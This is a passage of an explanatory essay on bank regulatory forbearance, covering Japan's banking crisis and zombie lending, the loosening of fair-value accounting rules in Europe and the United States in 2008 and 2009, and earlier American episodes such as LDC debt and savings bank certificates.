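Japanese share prices peaked at the end of 1989. They fell roughly 60 percent within three years, and commercial land lost about half its value in the decade after 1992, according to *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008). Both declines hurt banks, which had lent heavily against land and owned large stakes in their customers.

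Japan had no general banking crisis until November 1997, seven years after land prices in its largest cities began to fall. *The Japanese Banking Crisis* (Himino, 2021) compares this delay with those in nine other crises in rich countries since 1990, none of which began more than three years after property prices peaked. Sweden's began in the same year that its prices peaked. Himino headed Japan's bank supervision agency when the book appeared and had spent his career in financial regulation, so the book is well informed but also partly defends his former colleagues.

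### Hidden losses

In April 1992 the Ministry of Finance, which then supervised the banks, announced that the 21 largest had 7 to 8 trillion yen of loans in arrears. Collateral and guarantees covered all but 2 to 3 trillion of this, and the banks had 17 trillion yen of unrealised gains on securities. But the Ministry left out loans made by the banks' affiliated finance companies and loans on which the bank was lending the borrower the money to pay the interest. The Ministry and the Bank of Japan (the central bank) privately estimated that year that bad loans in the whole banking system totalled 30 to 50 trillion yen, compared with the banks' combined capital of about 30 trillion.

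The Ministry had a lot of control over what banks reported. Its officials met bankers each spring to settle how the banks would present their annual results, and banks needed official approval to set money aside against bad loans. In August 1992 the Ministry called for patience. It hoped that banks could absorb their losses over several years out of annual profits and gains on the shares they held, and that land prices would stop falling.

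According to Himino, banks had recognised about half of their eventual loan losses before the crisis. But land prices kept falling, and new bad loans appeared faster than banks could write off the old ones.

### The housing lenders

The jusen were seven housing finance companies that banks had founded and still owned. They had lent about 13 trillion yen, much of it to commercial property developers, and most of the loans went bad. About 30 percent of their borrowing came from the founding banks, another 30 percent from other banks and 40 percent from politically powerful agricultural cooperatives. A founding bank might have done best to let its jusen go bankrupt, but the other lenders would then have felt betrayed and pulled their money out of the remaining jusen.

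In 1996 the government proposed to spend 0.7 trillion yen of public money on winding up the jusen, so that the cooperatives would not have to bear the losses. Parliament agreed, but the public was furious about paying for reckless lenders. Himino reports that the anger made it politically untenable to ask for more public money. The 0.7 trillion yen was less than 2 percent of the 40 trillion yen of bad loans that the Ministry had acknowledged by then.

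Parliament also raised deposit insurance premiums sevenfold that year, but it allowed the insurer to take government-guaranteed loans only for dealing with credit cooperatives, the smallest lenders. By March 1997 the insurer had used up its reserves. Like the American thrift insurer ten years earlier, it could not afford to close a large institution.

### The crisis of 1997 and the new accounting options

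In November 1997 Sanyo Securities, a medium-sized broker, failed and defaulted on a loan of about $10 million from another financial institution. This was the first default in the history of the Japanese interbank market, which began to freeze up within days. Hokkaido Takushoku Bank, one of the 20 largest banks, and Yamaichi Securities, one of the four largest brokers, collapsed later that month. On 26 November depositors queued outside bank branches across the country.

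A law passed in 1996 required supervisors, from April 1998, to act against internationally active banks whose capital ratios were too low. Between December 1997 and March 1998, the government introduced three measures to raise those ratios (Daigo, Yonetani and Marumo 1999). They allowed banks to value their shareholdings at cost, revalue their property at current market prices, and receive public funds.

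A bank could therefore value shares that had fallen at their purchase price, and land it had bought cheaply decades before at its current market price. The American Bank Board had likewise used market values only where they made thrifts look healthier. An analyst quoted by The Japan Times (1998) expected the average capital ratio of the 19 major banks to rise by about 1 percentage point, with 2 to 3 trillion yen coming from public money and 3.5 trillion yen from revaluing land. On those figures, revaluing land the banks already owned would provide more than half of the additional capital.

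The government had a serious reason for doing this. The same analyst said that many banks were cutting back on lending to keep their ratios above 8 percent, and Himino cites an estimate that the credit squeeze reduced economic growth by 1.6 percentage points. But the share option seems to have done little to improve investors' view of the banks, since Daigo and colleagues found that its announcement had only a limited effect on stock prices.

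The public money was far too little. In March 1998, 21 banks received a total of 1.8 trillion yen, about what it cost to help another bank take over Hokkaido Takushoku. Two of the 21 failed and came under state ownership within the year, as the New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Capital Injections* recounts. One of them, the Long-Term Credit Bank, turned out to owe 2.7 trillion yen more than its assets were worth, a shortfall equal to 11 percent of those assets.

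### Future tax savings as capital

Banks made a larger addition to their reported capital in the accounts for the fiscal year that began in April 1998, when they started to record deferred tax assets. A bank that sets money aside against a bad loan often can't deduct it from taxable income until the loss is final, so it pays tax now and expects to pay less later. Deferred tax accounting lets the bank record that expected saving as an asset immediately.

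Suppose a bank has assets of 1,050 and debts of 1,000, and sets aside 60 against bad loans. At a tax rate of 40 percent, it expects to save 24 in tax when it can eventually deduct the 60.

| | Before setting money aside | Afterwards, without the tax asset | Afterwards, with the tax asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and other assets | 1,050 | 990 | 990 |
| Expected tax saving | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Debts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
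| Capital | 50 | −10 | 14 |

The bank will receive the 24 only if it earns another 60 of taxable profit before its right to the deduction expires. If the supervisor closes the bank first, the tax asset will not help pay the depositors, so this kind of capital is worth least at a bank close to failing.

Skinner's *The rise of deferred tax assets in Japan* (2008) found that the major banks recorded 6.6 trillion yen of net deferred tax assets when they adopted deferred tax accounting, and that they would have been insolvent without these assets. Skinner concludes that regulators used the new accounting as part of a strategy of forbearance. Deferred tax accounting is normal in many countries, and adopting it could have been an honest reform. But counting the expected tax savings as capital was lenient at these banks, because they had little prospect of earning the profits needed to use them.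 Hoshi and Kashyap's *Solutions to the Japanese Banking Crisis* reports that the banking sector made operating losses every year from fiscal 1993 to fiscal 2002.

### Zombie lending

Leniency towards banks gave them a reason to be lenient towards their borrowers. Suppose a builder owes a bank 100 at 3 percent interest and can't pay, and the builder's assets would sell for 40. If the bank forecloses, it loses 60, which may push its capital below the required minimum. If it lends the builder another 3, the builder can pay this year's interest on time, and the bank doesn't have to report a bad loan. If the bank does this every year, the builder owes 134 after ten years, and the bank still hasn't recorded a loss. Low interest rates made this practice cheap to continue.

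A bank that could not hide the problem completely could cut the builder's interest rate or forgive part of the debt. From 1999 regulators expected banks to set aside about 70 percent of the unsecured part of a "doubtful" loan, but only about 15 percent for a "substandard" one. Caballero and colleagues explain that restructuring a loan usually moved it into the "substandard" category. If 60 of the builder's debt was unsecured, restructuring would reduce the amount the bank needed to set aside from 42 to 9.

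Zombie lending is the extension of new credit to borrowers who cannot repay, so that the lender can avoid recording a loss. Peek and Rosengren (2003), in *Unnatural Selection*, looked for it in records that linked individual lenders to companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 1993 to 1999. They estimated how the chance that a bank increased its lending to a company depended on the financial condition of the bank and the company, controlling for the company's size, industry and sales growth.

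Companies with lower profits and less cash were more likely to get additional credit. Banks whose reported capital was within 2 percentage points of the required minimum were more likely to increase their lending, and somewhat weaker evidence suggests that they favoured financially weak companies more than other banks did. The published article (Peek and Rosengren 2005) reports the same connection with low capital. A bank's share price made no significant difference in the main test, which suggests that banks were responding more to their reported capital ratio than to their actual health.

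Low profits had about six times as large an effect on lending by a company's main bank as on lending by insurers and other non-bank lenders outside its business group, where the effect was not statistically significant. Weak companies' greater need to borrow might therefore explain only part of the pattern. Between 1996 and 1998, the share prices of companies that received more credit fell by about 2.4 percent over the following year, relative to those of other companies. This suggests that main banks were not simply lending to troubled customers they knew were about to recover.

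### The cost to healthy competitors

A builder that survives on such loans can bid for contracts below cost, and it keeps workers whom a better firm would have hired. Its healthy competitors earn less and have less reason to expand. Insolvent American thrifts had hurt sound thrifts in a similar way by bidding up deposit rates. In Japan the damage spread beyond banking to healthy construction firms, shops and wholesalers.

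To identify zombie companies, Caballero and colleagues studied between 1,844 and 2,506 listed companies a year from 1981 to 2002. They calculated the least interest each company could plausibly have paid, given market rates and the kinds of debt it had. If a company paid less than that, they inferred that its bank was subsidising it and classified it as a zombie. They didn't use profits to identify zombies, because industries full of zombies would then have done badly by definition.

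Zombies made up between 5 and 15 percent of the companies until 1993, and more than 25 percent in every year after 1994. They were smaller than average and held about 15 percent of all assets by the end of the period. Their share of assets rose from 3 to 10 percent in manufacturing, where companies faced foreign competition, and from 4 to 20 percent in construction.

The table shows how much more a typical healthy company would have invested and hired between 1993 and 2002 if the zombies' share of its industry had stayed at the 1981 to 1992 average. Lower estimates are in brackets.

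| Industry | Lost investment, as % of the company's capital stock | Typical investment in one year, as % of capital stock | Lost employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale | 43 (17) | 12 | 12 (4) |
| Retail | 19 (7) | 19 | 6 (2) |
| Construction | 30 (12) | 14 | 9 (3) |
| Real estate | 28 (11) | 9 | 10 (3) |
| Services | 30 (12) | 22 | 11 (4) |

An industry in trouble would have more zombies and less investment even if the zombies did healthy companies no harm. Caballero and colleagues therefore compared healthy companies with zombies in the same industry and year, so that anything affecting both equally would cancel out. When zombies' share of an industry's assets was 10 percentage points higher, healthy companies' annual investment relative to that of zombies was lower by about 0.9 percent of capital stock, although one would ordinarily expect healthy companies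 to gain ground as their rivals weakened. A similar test on American companies found no such effect.

This comparison can't show how much of the gap came from healthy companies investing less and how much from zombies investing more. The lower estimates in the table use only the gap. The higher ones also count the general fall in investment in industries with many zombies, though part of that fall probably had other causes. The evidence on jobs is weaker, because the employment effect is small enough to be due to chance once the estimates allow for each company's sales growth.

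A low interest rate is also an imperfect sign that a business is hopeless. Himino cites later research by Nakamura and Fukuda, who found that most of the zombie companies recovered in the first half of the 2000s. The banks may have been right to be patient with some of them, but their recovery does not compensate the competitors that had cut back in the meantime.

### How the policy ended

In October 1998 parliament raised the public money available for the banks to 60 trillion yen, or 11 percent of annual national output, and gave the government power to nationalise failed banks. A new Financial Supervisory Agency, with 403 staff at its headquarters, had taken over supervision from the Ministry of Finance in June. Its head of inspection told inspectors to think of themselves as radiographers, who take accurate X-rays and leave the diagnosis to doctors.

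Inspectors examined the loans of all 143 banks, and by March 1999 the government had put another 7.5 trillion yen into the major banks. Caballero and colleagues argue that this was too little to remove the banks' incentive to keep lending to zombie firms. Officials kept saying the worst was over. A vice-minister predicted in February 1999 that the banking problems would end "within a matter of weeks", and in 2002 the agency, by then called the Financial Services Agency, still maintained that banks had enough capital.

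A large supermarket group failed in September 2001. Its bonds had been trading far below face value, yet its banks had not classified their loans to it as doubtful. The agency responded with special inspections of bank loans to large borrowers that investors already distrusted. Inspectors discussed these loans with the major banks while the banks were still preparing their accounts, instead of waiting until the accounts were published. From April 2002 the agency also told major banks to remove half of any newly doubtful loans from their books within a year and 80 percent within two.

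In September 2002 the prime minister replaced the minister responsible with Heizo Takenaka, who thought the agency had been paralysed by its need to appear infallible. His October 2002 programme set a target of halving the major banks' bad-loan ratio by March 2005. Banks had to value doubtful loans by the payments they realistically expected to receive, and all banks lending to the same large borrower had to classify it the same way. The agency would publish the total difference between the banks' own assessments and its inspectors' findings, and could penalise banks that let the gap persist.

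Share prices fell to a record low on 28 April 2003, as investors waited for the results of another special inspection. But the accounts that banks published in May showed fewer bad loans than the year before. Himino infers that the previous inspection had already found most of the losses, and that Takenaka's public fight with the banks helped convince investors that nobody was hiding more.

Resona, one of the largest banks, was the main exception. The Risk.net report *Japan's Resona asks for government bailout* puts its capital ratio at just under 8 percent in September 2002 and attributes the later drop to stricter treatment of deferred tax assets. By the end of March 2003 the ratio was 2 percent, below the 4 percent minimum for domestic banks, and Resona applied for 1.96 trillion yen of public capital, according to Tsuru's *Toward Reconstruction of Banks*. The government supplied the money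 and replaced the management but did not wipe out the shareholders. This treatment combined strictness with leniency, since Resona had to admit that it had breached the capital rule but its owners escaped part of the losses.

In November 2003 the government nationalised Ashikaga, a regional bank whose debts exceeded its assets. The major banks' bad-loan ratio fell from 8.4 percent in March 2002 to 2.9 percent in March 2005. An American boom was helping Japanese borrowers by then, so the inspections don't account for all of the improvement.

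### How much forbearance explains

Japan's economy might have stagnated even with strict supervisors. A company that is short of customers has little reason to invest, whatever the state of its bank. The government raised consumption and income taxes in 1997, shortly before the crisis, and prices then fell for years. A report summary from NIRA, a Japanese research institute, traces the slowdown to an ageing population, globalisation and the end of easy gains from catching up with richer countries. It lists bank forbearance, along with errors in monetary and fiscal policy, among the policy mistakes that made the slowdown worse.

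Forbearance probably deepened Japan's stagnation, especially in construction, property and trade, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. If zombie companies had been the main obstacle to growth, growth should have picked up strongly once banks stopped supporting them. But Himino shows that the economy's potential growth rate never rose above its 1990s level. Companies repaid debt and accumulated cash, and investment stayed low. The evidence from Caballero and colleagues is about healthy companies in particular industries, and they acknowledge that their estimates leave out economy-wide effects. They also don't claim to know whether the lost productivity outweighed the benefit of lower unemployment.

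Earlier action would also have required money that voters did not want to spend. In August 1992 Prime Minister Kiichi Miyazawa told a party seminar that he was willing to support the banks with public money if they needed it. He dropped the proposal after the top civil servant at the Ministry of Finance publicly ruled it out, business leaders rejected it, and the bankers' association said that banks would rely on their own efforts.

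The Ministry's reassuring figures gave the public little reason to support a rescue. Himino argues, however, that publishing the true figures before the money was available could have started a run. In 1927, a parliamentary debate on a bill to deal with bad loans revealed the condition of the major banks, and depositors rushed to withdraw their savings before the bill passed. Himino thinks a clean-up in 1992 would have cost less in total if it had not caused a collapse, but perhaps not dramatically less, because much of the money lent in the boom was already lost.

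Public opinion shifted after depositors saw large institutions fail. In December 1997, within weeks of the queues outside the banks, the ruling party agreed to make 30 trillion yen available, more than 40 times the amount that had caused outrage in the jusen bailout.

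## Accounting rules in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009

Ten years after Japan let its banks value fallen shares at their purchase price, Europe and the United States relaxed their own accounting rules in a much larger crisis. This time the troubled assets were mostly mortgage-backed securities, which pay holders from the monthly payments on large pools of home loans. American house prices fell from 2007, borrowers defaulted, and many of these securities soon had hardly any buyers.

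Two private bodies wrote the accounting rules. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), in London, set the standards that listed companies in the European Union follow. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had delegated the job to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Although both boards were formally independent, they gave way to politicians within weeks.

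### How a fall in price reaches a bank's capital

Fair value is the price an asset would sell for today in an orderly sale, so prices from forced sales don't count. The bank uses the market price if an active market exists and otherwise estimates the value with a model.

Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000 and capital of 50, and one of its assets is a security it bought for 100. The price falls to 70, but the bank expects to lose only 5 to defaults over the security's life. *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (Laux and Leuz, 2009) describes the American rules, under which the effect on capital depended on how the bank had classified the security and whether it judged the fall to be temporary. The table leaves out tax.

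| Classification | Value on the balance sheet | Loss deducted from regulatory capital |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | 70 | 30 |
| Available for sale, fall judged temporary | 70 | 0 |
| Available for sale, fall judged lasting | 70 | 30 |
| Held to maturity, fall judged temporary | 100 | 0 |
| Held to maturity, fall judged lasting | 70 | 30 |

A loss of 30 would reduce the bank's capital to 20 and its assets to 970, lowering its capital ratio from 5 percent to about 2 percent. To get back to 5 percent without new capital, it would have to sell 570 of its remaining assets and use the money to repay debt. Banks therefore had good reason to care about the classification.

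Banks were supposed to classify a security as "held to maturity" only if they intended to keep it until it matured and were able to. But Kim, Kim and Ryan (2024), in *Banks' Motivations for Designating Securities as Held to Maturity*, found that banks use this category when it brings better accounting and capital treatment, rather than because they have a distinct intention to hold. When interest rates later rose, American banks moved $1 trillion of securities into the category, and *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* found that the more vulnerable banks were more likely to do so.

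### Europe, October 2008

The international standard, IAS 39, did not let banks move securities out of the trading category, while American rules allowed it in rare circumstances. As banks' losses mounted, European leaders and finance ministers complained that the difference put European banks at a disadvantage.

The IASB normally publishes a draft of any change and invites comments. This time its trustees let it suspend that procedure, and it wrote the amendment in about a week, according to a briefing by the accounting firm KPMG in The Philippine Star (2008). The board issued the amendment on 13 October. In the press release from the IASB (2008), its chairman, David Tweedie, said the response was "consistent with the request made by European leaders and finance ministers" and urged that companies be allowed to use the amendment "rapidly and without modification".

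Tweedie had reason to worry about modification, because international standards bind European companies only after the European Commission adopts them into law, and the Commission can leave out parts it dislikes. It had left out parts of IAS 39 in 2004, and in October 2008 it threatened to do so again, which would have left Europe with its own version of an international standard. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1004/2008* (2008) made the amendment law two days after the board issued it.

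The amendment also let banks choose a reclassification date after seeing how prices had moved. A bank that reclassified an asset before 1 November could backdate the change to any date from 1 July, as IAS Plus' *Revised IAS 39 reclassification amendments* (2008) explains. If the security in the example was a trading asset worth 100 on 1 July and 70 at the end of October, the bank could reclassify it at 100 and leave the loss of 30 out of its accounts, unless the fall was severe enough to count as an impairment.

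The part of the amendment that let a bank look back over four months and pick the date for moving an asset is hard to see as anything but forbearance. A wish to stop using prices from a broken market might justify moving the asset, but only at its current value.

### The United States, March and April 2009

American banks mostly complained about the impairment rule, which required them to write an asset down all the way to fair value once a fall in its value no longer counted as temporary. Paul Kanjorski, who chaired the House subcommittee on capital markets, cited the Federal Home Loan Bank of Atlanta, which expected to lose $44,000 on three mortgage-backed securities, starting in about 15 years, but had to record a loss of $87.3 million. In *Opening Statement of Congressman Paul E. Kanjorski*, Kanjorski (2009) called the result absurd.

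In the bank bailout law of October 2008, Congress had ordered a study of fair value accounting. The SEC's staff reported in December that such accounting did not appear to have played a meaningful role in that year's bank failures. The staff advised against suspending it, but recommended clearer guidance on valuing securities that rarely traded and a review of the rules on impairment.

At a hearing of his subcommittee on 12 March 2009, Kanjorski warned that if the standard-setters did not act, "the Congress will have no other option than to act itself". He also asked bank supervisors to consider "granting reasonable forbearance". He argued that taxpayers were now the main investors in banks and had to supply new capital whenever an accounting rule lowered the value of an asset.

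The House Committee on Financial Services' transcript, *Mark-to-Market Accounting* (2009), records how FASB's timetable changed. FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, said the board would probably publish its guidance for comment in early April. Kanjorski replied that three bills were pending and guaranteed that one would be law before then. Another congressman, Gary Ackerman, asked whether the board would finish within three weeks. Herz said he would have to talk to the other board members and would do so that night, but when pressed again he said yes.

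FASB published proposals five days later and voted on 2 April, three weeks after the hearing. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009), companies could apply the new rules to their accounts for the first quarter, which had already ended.

The board conceded less on valuation than it had proposed. Its draft would have presumed that every sale in an inactive market was distressed unless someone showed otherwise, which would have let banks disregard many low prices. The final version dropped that presumption (IAS Plus, 2009). According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2009), the final version did not change the existing rules and only emphasised the flexibility they already gave.

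The impairment guidance let banks deduct smaller losses from their reported income. A bank now had to split a lasting fall in a security's value into the part due to expected defaults and the part due to everything else, such as a lack of buyers. If the bank did not intend to sell the security and probably would not have to, only the first part reduced its income. In the example, the charge to income shrinks from 30 to 5. The other 25 still appears in the accounts, but in a separate item that, for debt securities, American supervisors left out of regulatory capital.

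The Journal of Accountancy reported that the guidance passed by three votes to two. One dissenter, Marc Siegel, said he feared that "this change will result in fewer impairments being recognized". The other, Thomas Linsmeier, accused his colleagues of changing accounting rules to deal with a regulatory capital problem that he thought bank regulators should have handled themselves. Treasury & Risk's *Fair value twist* (2009) quotes both.

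The impairment change is easier to defend as an honest revision than Europe's backdating. The Atlanta example pointed to a fault in the rule that would have mattered in any year, and investors could still see both parts of the loss. But FASB made the change just as banks were finding the old rule hard to avoid. At the end of 2008, Citigroup had $19 billion of unrealised losses on securities outside its trading category and had recognised only $2.8 billion of them as lasting. Laux and Leuz attribute the growing pressure on FASB in early 2009 to banks finding it harder to argue that such losses were temporary.

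### Who used the relief, and what happened to them

The best evidence on the European change comes from *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis* (Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske, 2023), which covers 302 listed banks in 39 countries that used international standards. In 2008, 124 of the banks reclassified assets, which increased regulatory capital at 82 of them.

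The total gain was about €19.1 billion. That year, the same group of banks received €107.8 billion from governments and €29.7 billion from investors. The median gain among banks that benefited was only 0.09 percent of risk-weighted assets, though a few banks gained more than 1 percent. In 2009, when banks could no longer backdate, only eight gained anything, and their total gain was less than €0.5 billion.

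Banks with above-median capital were about 20 percentage points less likely to reclassify than other banks, after allowing for profits and other differences. Weakly capitalised banks might also have reclassified to improve their reported earnings, so Bischof and colleagues used differences between countries to separate this motive from the need to meet capital requirements. Some countries' supervisors already ignored price changes on available-for-sale securities when calculating capital, so banks there gained little or no capital by moving them. Among banks that used the option, those in such countries were 17 to 26 percentage points less likely to move these securities. This is good evidence that banks reclassified partly because of capital requirements.

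When the IASB announced the amendment, shares in the banks that would later gain capital from it did about 0.9 percent worse than their national market, a difference that could plausibly be chance. Announcements of government support, by contrast, raised bank shares by as much as 4.9 percent. Only 42 of the 124 banks published everything the rules required about their reclassifications. At the others, the gap between the buying and selling prices of their shares widened, a common sign that investors are less sure what a company is worth.

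The banks that gained capital remained weak. In the European stress test of 2011, their capital under the bad scenario for 2012 averaged 6.7 percent, against 8.3 percent at other banks in the sample. Between September 2008 and July 2012, their shares lost roughly half their value, while those of other banks lost slightly less than a fifth. Bischof and colleagues do not claim that reclassifying caused this. Weak banks were the most likely to use the option, and they would probably have done worse anyway. But the relief did not make them strong, and the banks that used it without also getting government support had the sharpest fall in credit ratings.

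American investors seem to have welcomed looser rules. *Accounting discretion of banks during a financial crisis* (Laeven and Huizinga, 2009) found that shares of banks with large holdings of mortgage-backed securities rose on news that fair value rules would be relaxed. This rise does not show that the change was good for the public, since forbearance can benefit a weak bank's owners at others' expense.

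*Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis* (Huizinga and Laeven, 2012), the published version of the same research, found that American banks overstated their regulatory capital and the value of their distressed assets. Distressed banks used their freedom in classifying mortgage-backed securities to inflate their books. According to Laux and Leuz's summary of the earlier version, investors in 2008 valued banks' mortgage-backed securities, relative to their reported values, about 20 percent lower than banks' other securities. Banks were thus already understating losses before FASB relaxed its rules.

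### Did fair value make the crisis worse?

William Isaac, a former chairman of the FDIC, told the March hearing that the accounting regime was "misleading and destructive". Economists made the argument more carefully. In a crisis the few buyers with cash can demand low prices, so the market price may reflect how desperate sellers are and be a poor guide to what the asset will eventually pay. Franklin Allen and Elena Carletti showed in 2008 how losses can then spread. When one bank sells an asset at a low price, other banks have to mark the same asset down to that price, and a sound bank may breach its capital requirement and have to sell too.

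Guillaume Plantin, Haresh Sapra and Hyun Song Shin found that this could happen even without a capital requirement, if managers care about this year's reported profit. Suppose a security will eventually pay 95 and would sell for 85 today, but a manager expects other banks' sales to push the price down to 70 by the end of the year. If she waits, she has to report a value of 70, so she sells at 85 and gives up 10. Other managers reason the same way, and their sales push the price down to 70.

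Laux and Leuz accept that this could happen but find little evidence that it did. At large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), trading assets made up only about 12 percent of total assets before the crisis. Loans made up about half, and banks generally carried them at cost. Among 31 holding companies that failed between January 2007 and July 2009, loans made up about three-quarters of assets, and trading assets played essentially no role. Most banks also weren't marking mortgage securities to panic prices, and many were using their own models by the end of 2007.

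Laux and Leuz found that banks' reported values were too high, which is evidence against the claim that fair-value accounting forced excessive write-downs. In 2008 the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold $30.6 billion of mortgage-backed debt for 22 cents on the dollar, after carrying it at a value 65 percent above the sale price. The sale may have been at a distressed price, so a comparison for ordinary loans, which does not rely on market prices, is more informative. At the four largest bank holding companies, even the lowest outside estimate of future loan losses was at least 45 percent above the figure implied by the bank's own accounts. Some of the outside estimates drew on the government's deliberately severe 2009 stress test, but one dated from January, before the test existed.

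This makes it unlikely that fair value accounting was a major cause of the crisis, but it does not show that fair value is harmless. Laux and Leuz point out that its effects may have been small because the rules kept most price changes out of banks' capital. Nobody has settled how far market prices were distorted. In April 2008 the Bank of England estimated that an index of mortgage securities overstated likely losses by more than 20 percent, yet the index was considerably lower in October 2009, after the worst of the crisis had passed.

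Even if prices were misleading, supervisors could have addressed the problem without changing banks' accounts. Kevin Bailey, of the agency that supervises national banks, told the hearing that supervisors had significant discretion over which accounting rules to use in calculating capital. They could have openly lowered the requirement temporarily without changing the information investors received. But Bailey also said that a change in the accounting rules would affect capital immediately. Changing the rules through FASB therefore gave banks relief without any supervisor having to announce a lower standard.

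### Why independent boards gave way

Neither board could enforce its own rules. The IASB needed the European Commission to turn its standards into law. FASB's authority came from the SEC, and Congress could override both FASB and the SEC. One of the bills before Congress in March 2009 would have created a new federal board to oversee accounting standards. Herz had testified that it was not a standard-setter's job to soften the economic effects of honest reporting, but a board that refused to compromise risked losing control of the rules. Giving up one rule to protect the rest was a reasonable choice each time, but it taught politicians that pressure worked. Forvis Mazars' *IFRS newsletter* (2008) reports that soon after the October amendment, the Commission sent the IASB a list of other issues it wanted resolved for the 2008 accounts.

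Competition between the two boards made it harder for them to resist pressure. European ministers needed to argue only that American banks had an option theirs lacked, not that fair value was wrong. When a congressman brought up Europe's change at the March hearing, Herz answered that "they did it to conform with our rules".

He was right about the written rule, but American banks had hardly used the option. Regulators interpreted "rare circumstances" strictly, and Laux and Leuz knew of only one major American bank holding company, Citigroup, that had reclassified securities this way. It moved about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2008, after Europe had acted. Europe's rule matched the wording of the American one but was much looser in practice.

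The loosening stopped in 2009, though each board could have kept matching the other's latest concession. The IASB asked for views on the new American impairment guidance and received more than 60 letters, mostly from financial institutions, supervisors and national standard-setters. IAS Plus' *Financial Instruments* reports that none recommended adopting the guidance in full.

Both boards later replaced their rules on loan losses, which had let banks wait until a loss was probable before recording it. The new standards require banks to set money aside for expected losses from the time they make a loan. They took effect in 2018 under the international rules and in 2020 for large American banks. In March 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic, Congress let American banks postpone the new standard.

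## Cases in which waiting did less harm or paid off

While the Bank Board was letting insolvent thrifts grow, other American supervisors were lenient towards several groups of banks, and most of those banks survived. In 2020, supervisors relaxed rules for nearly the whole industry, and very few banks failed. These episodes are the best evidence that forbearance can do more good than harm, although something besides leniency also helped the banks in each case.

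### Loans to developing countries

In August 1982 Mexico's finance minister told American officials that Mexico could not make the next payment on its $80 billion of debt. By October 1983, 27 countries had rescheduled their bank debts or were negotiating to do so. The eight largest American banks had $55 billion of loans to less-developed countries (LDCs) at the end of 1982, according to the FDIC's *The LDC Debt Crisis*. Federal Reserve History's *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s* reports that at the nine largest, Latin American debt alone equaled 176 percent of capital.

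Some European supervisors made their banks set money aside against these loans, but American supervisors did not require large reserves, so American banks could keep the loans on their books at full value. William Seidman, who chaired the FDIC from 1985, wrote that seven or eight of the ten largest might otherwise have counted as insolvent.

Supervisors set no end date for this leniency, but they tightened capital requirements in the meantime. The largest banks previously had no numerical capital minimum. In 1983 Congress ordered supervisors to make all banks hold adequate capital, and from 1985 the minimum was 5.5 percent of assets for both large and small banks, according to the FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*. The table shows the combined position of the eight banks.

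| End of year | LDC loans ($bn) | Capital ($bn) | Reserves against all loan losses ($bn) | LDC loans as % of capital plus reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 54.7 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 217 |
| 1986 | 54.4 | 30.3 | 7.0 | 146 |
| 1987 | 52.7 | 25.0 | 17.1 | 125 |
| 1989 | 43.5 | 26.4 | 20.3 | 93 |

In May 1987 Citicorp became the first major bank to admit that it would not get all its money back, and set aside $3.3 billion. The others soon followed, and the eight banks together lost $5.5 billion that year. In 1989 the American government accepted that the debtors could not repay in full. Under the Brady Plan, named after the Treasury secretary, private lenders forgave $61 billion, about 32 percent of the $191 billion that 18 countries owed.

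Writing off 32 percent of their LDC loans at the end of 1982 would have left the eight banks with less than $8 billion of capital and reserves, about 1.4 percent of their assets. The same write-off four years later would have left them with almost $20 billion, or 3.4 percent, which gives a rough idea of what waiting achieved. No large American bank failed because of these loans, and the lenders' shareholders bore most of the losses.

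Seidman concluded that "the regulators made the right choice", but he had run one of the agencies responsible for the policy in its last years. The debtor countries' economies took a decade or more to recover, a harm that does not appear in any bank's accounts. Earlier leniency had also helped create the problem. The law limited a national bank's loans to any one borrower to 10 percent of its capital. In 1979 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them count a country's public agencies as separate borrowers if each could service its own debt and was borrowing for its own business. Without that ruling, almost all the largest banks would have exceeded the limit. Their LDC loans grew by half between the end of 1978 and the end of 1982, by which time supervisors felt they could not risk being strict.

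### Savings banks with net worth certificates

Mutual savings banks, most of them in the Northeast, have no shareholders. Rising interest rates hurt them the same way they hurt the thrifts, and many came to owe far more than their assets would sell for. The FDIC's *The Mutual Savings Bank Crisis* puts the gap at 25 to 30 percent, although most borrowers were still paying. An analyst warned in 1980 that the savings banks' collapse would cost the FDIC more than the $10 billion in its fund.

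The FDIC merged 11 failing savings banks into stronger institutions between November 1981 and October 1982, at a cost of about 12 percent of the failing banks' assets. Congress then authorised it to support other savings banks with net worth certificates. These worked like the certificates that thrifts swapped for their insurer's notes and counted as capital, but the FDIC attached much tighter conditions.

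A savings bank could join the certificate program only if its capital was no more than 3 percent of its assets, it had recent losses that did not come from mismanagement, and it had a detailed business plan. The FDIC restricted senior managers' contracts, watched the banks closely and did not let them try to solve their problems by growing. A bank that returned to profit had to use a third of its operating income to retire its certificates.

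Twenty-nine savings banks with about $40 billion of assets took part before the programme closed in October 1986. Interest rates fell, and 22 of the banks recovered. The other seven needed further help, which cost the FDIC just under $420 million, or 4.1 percent of their assets. The programme does not account for all of the drop in cost from 12 percent, because rates were falling by then and the banks that failed first may have been the weakest.

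Two of the 22 survivors failed later, Seamen's in 1990 and Dollar Dry Dock in 1992. Their failures cost the FDIC about $546 million, more than the seven failures during the programme. The FDIC attributes the two later failures to decisions the banks made after leaving the programme, which is plausible, since each had retired its certificates at least four years earlier. Prompt mergers did not always prevent later failures either. Four other savings banks that had taken over failing ones with FDIC help collapsed in 1991 or 1992.

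The thrifts did much worse after the same fall in interest rates, and fewer than a third of those insolvent at the end of 1982 had recovered by September 1986. The FDIC had picked savings banks with good loans and capable managers, so those banks would probably have done better than the thrifts under any policy. But many thrifts had used the time to move into risky property lending, the kind of risk-taking the FDIC's restraints were meant to prevent.

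### Farm and energy banks

By the mid-1980s, banks that had lent to farmers and oil producers were failing in growing numbers. Some members of Congress wanted to let farm banks spread their loan losses over several years. The three federal bank supervisors opposed such "accounting gimmicks" and in March 1986 announced a programme of their own.

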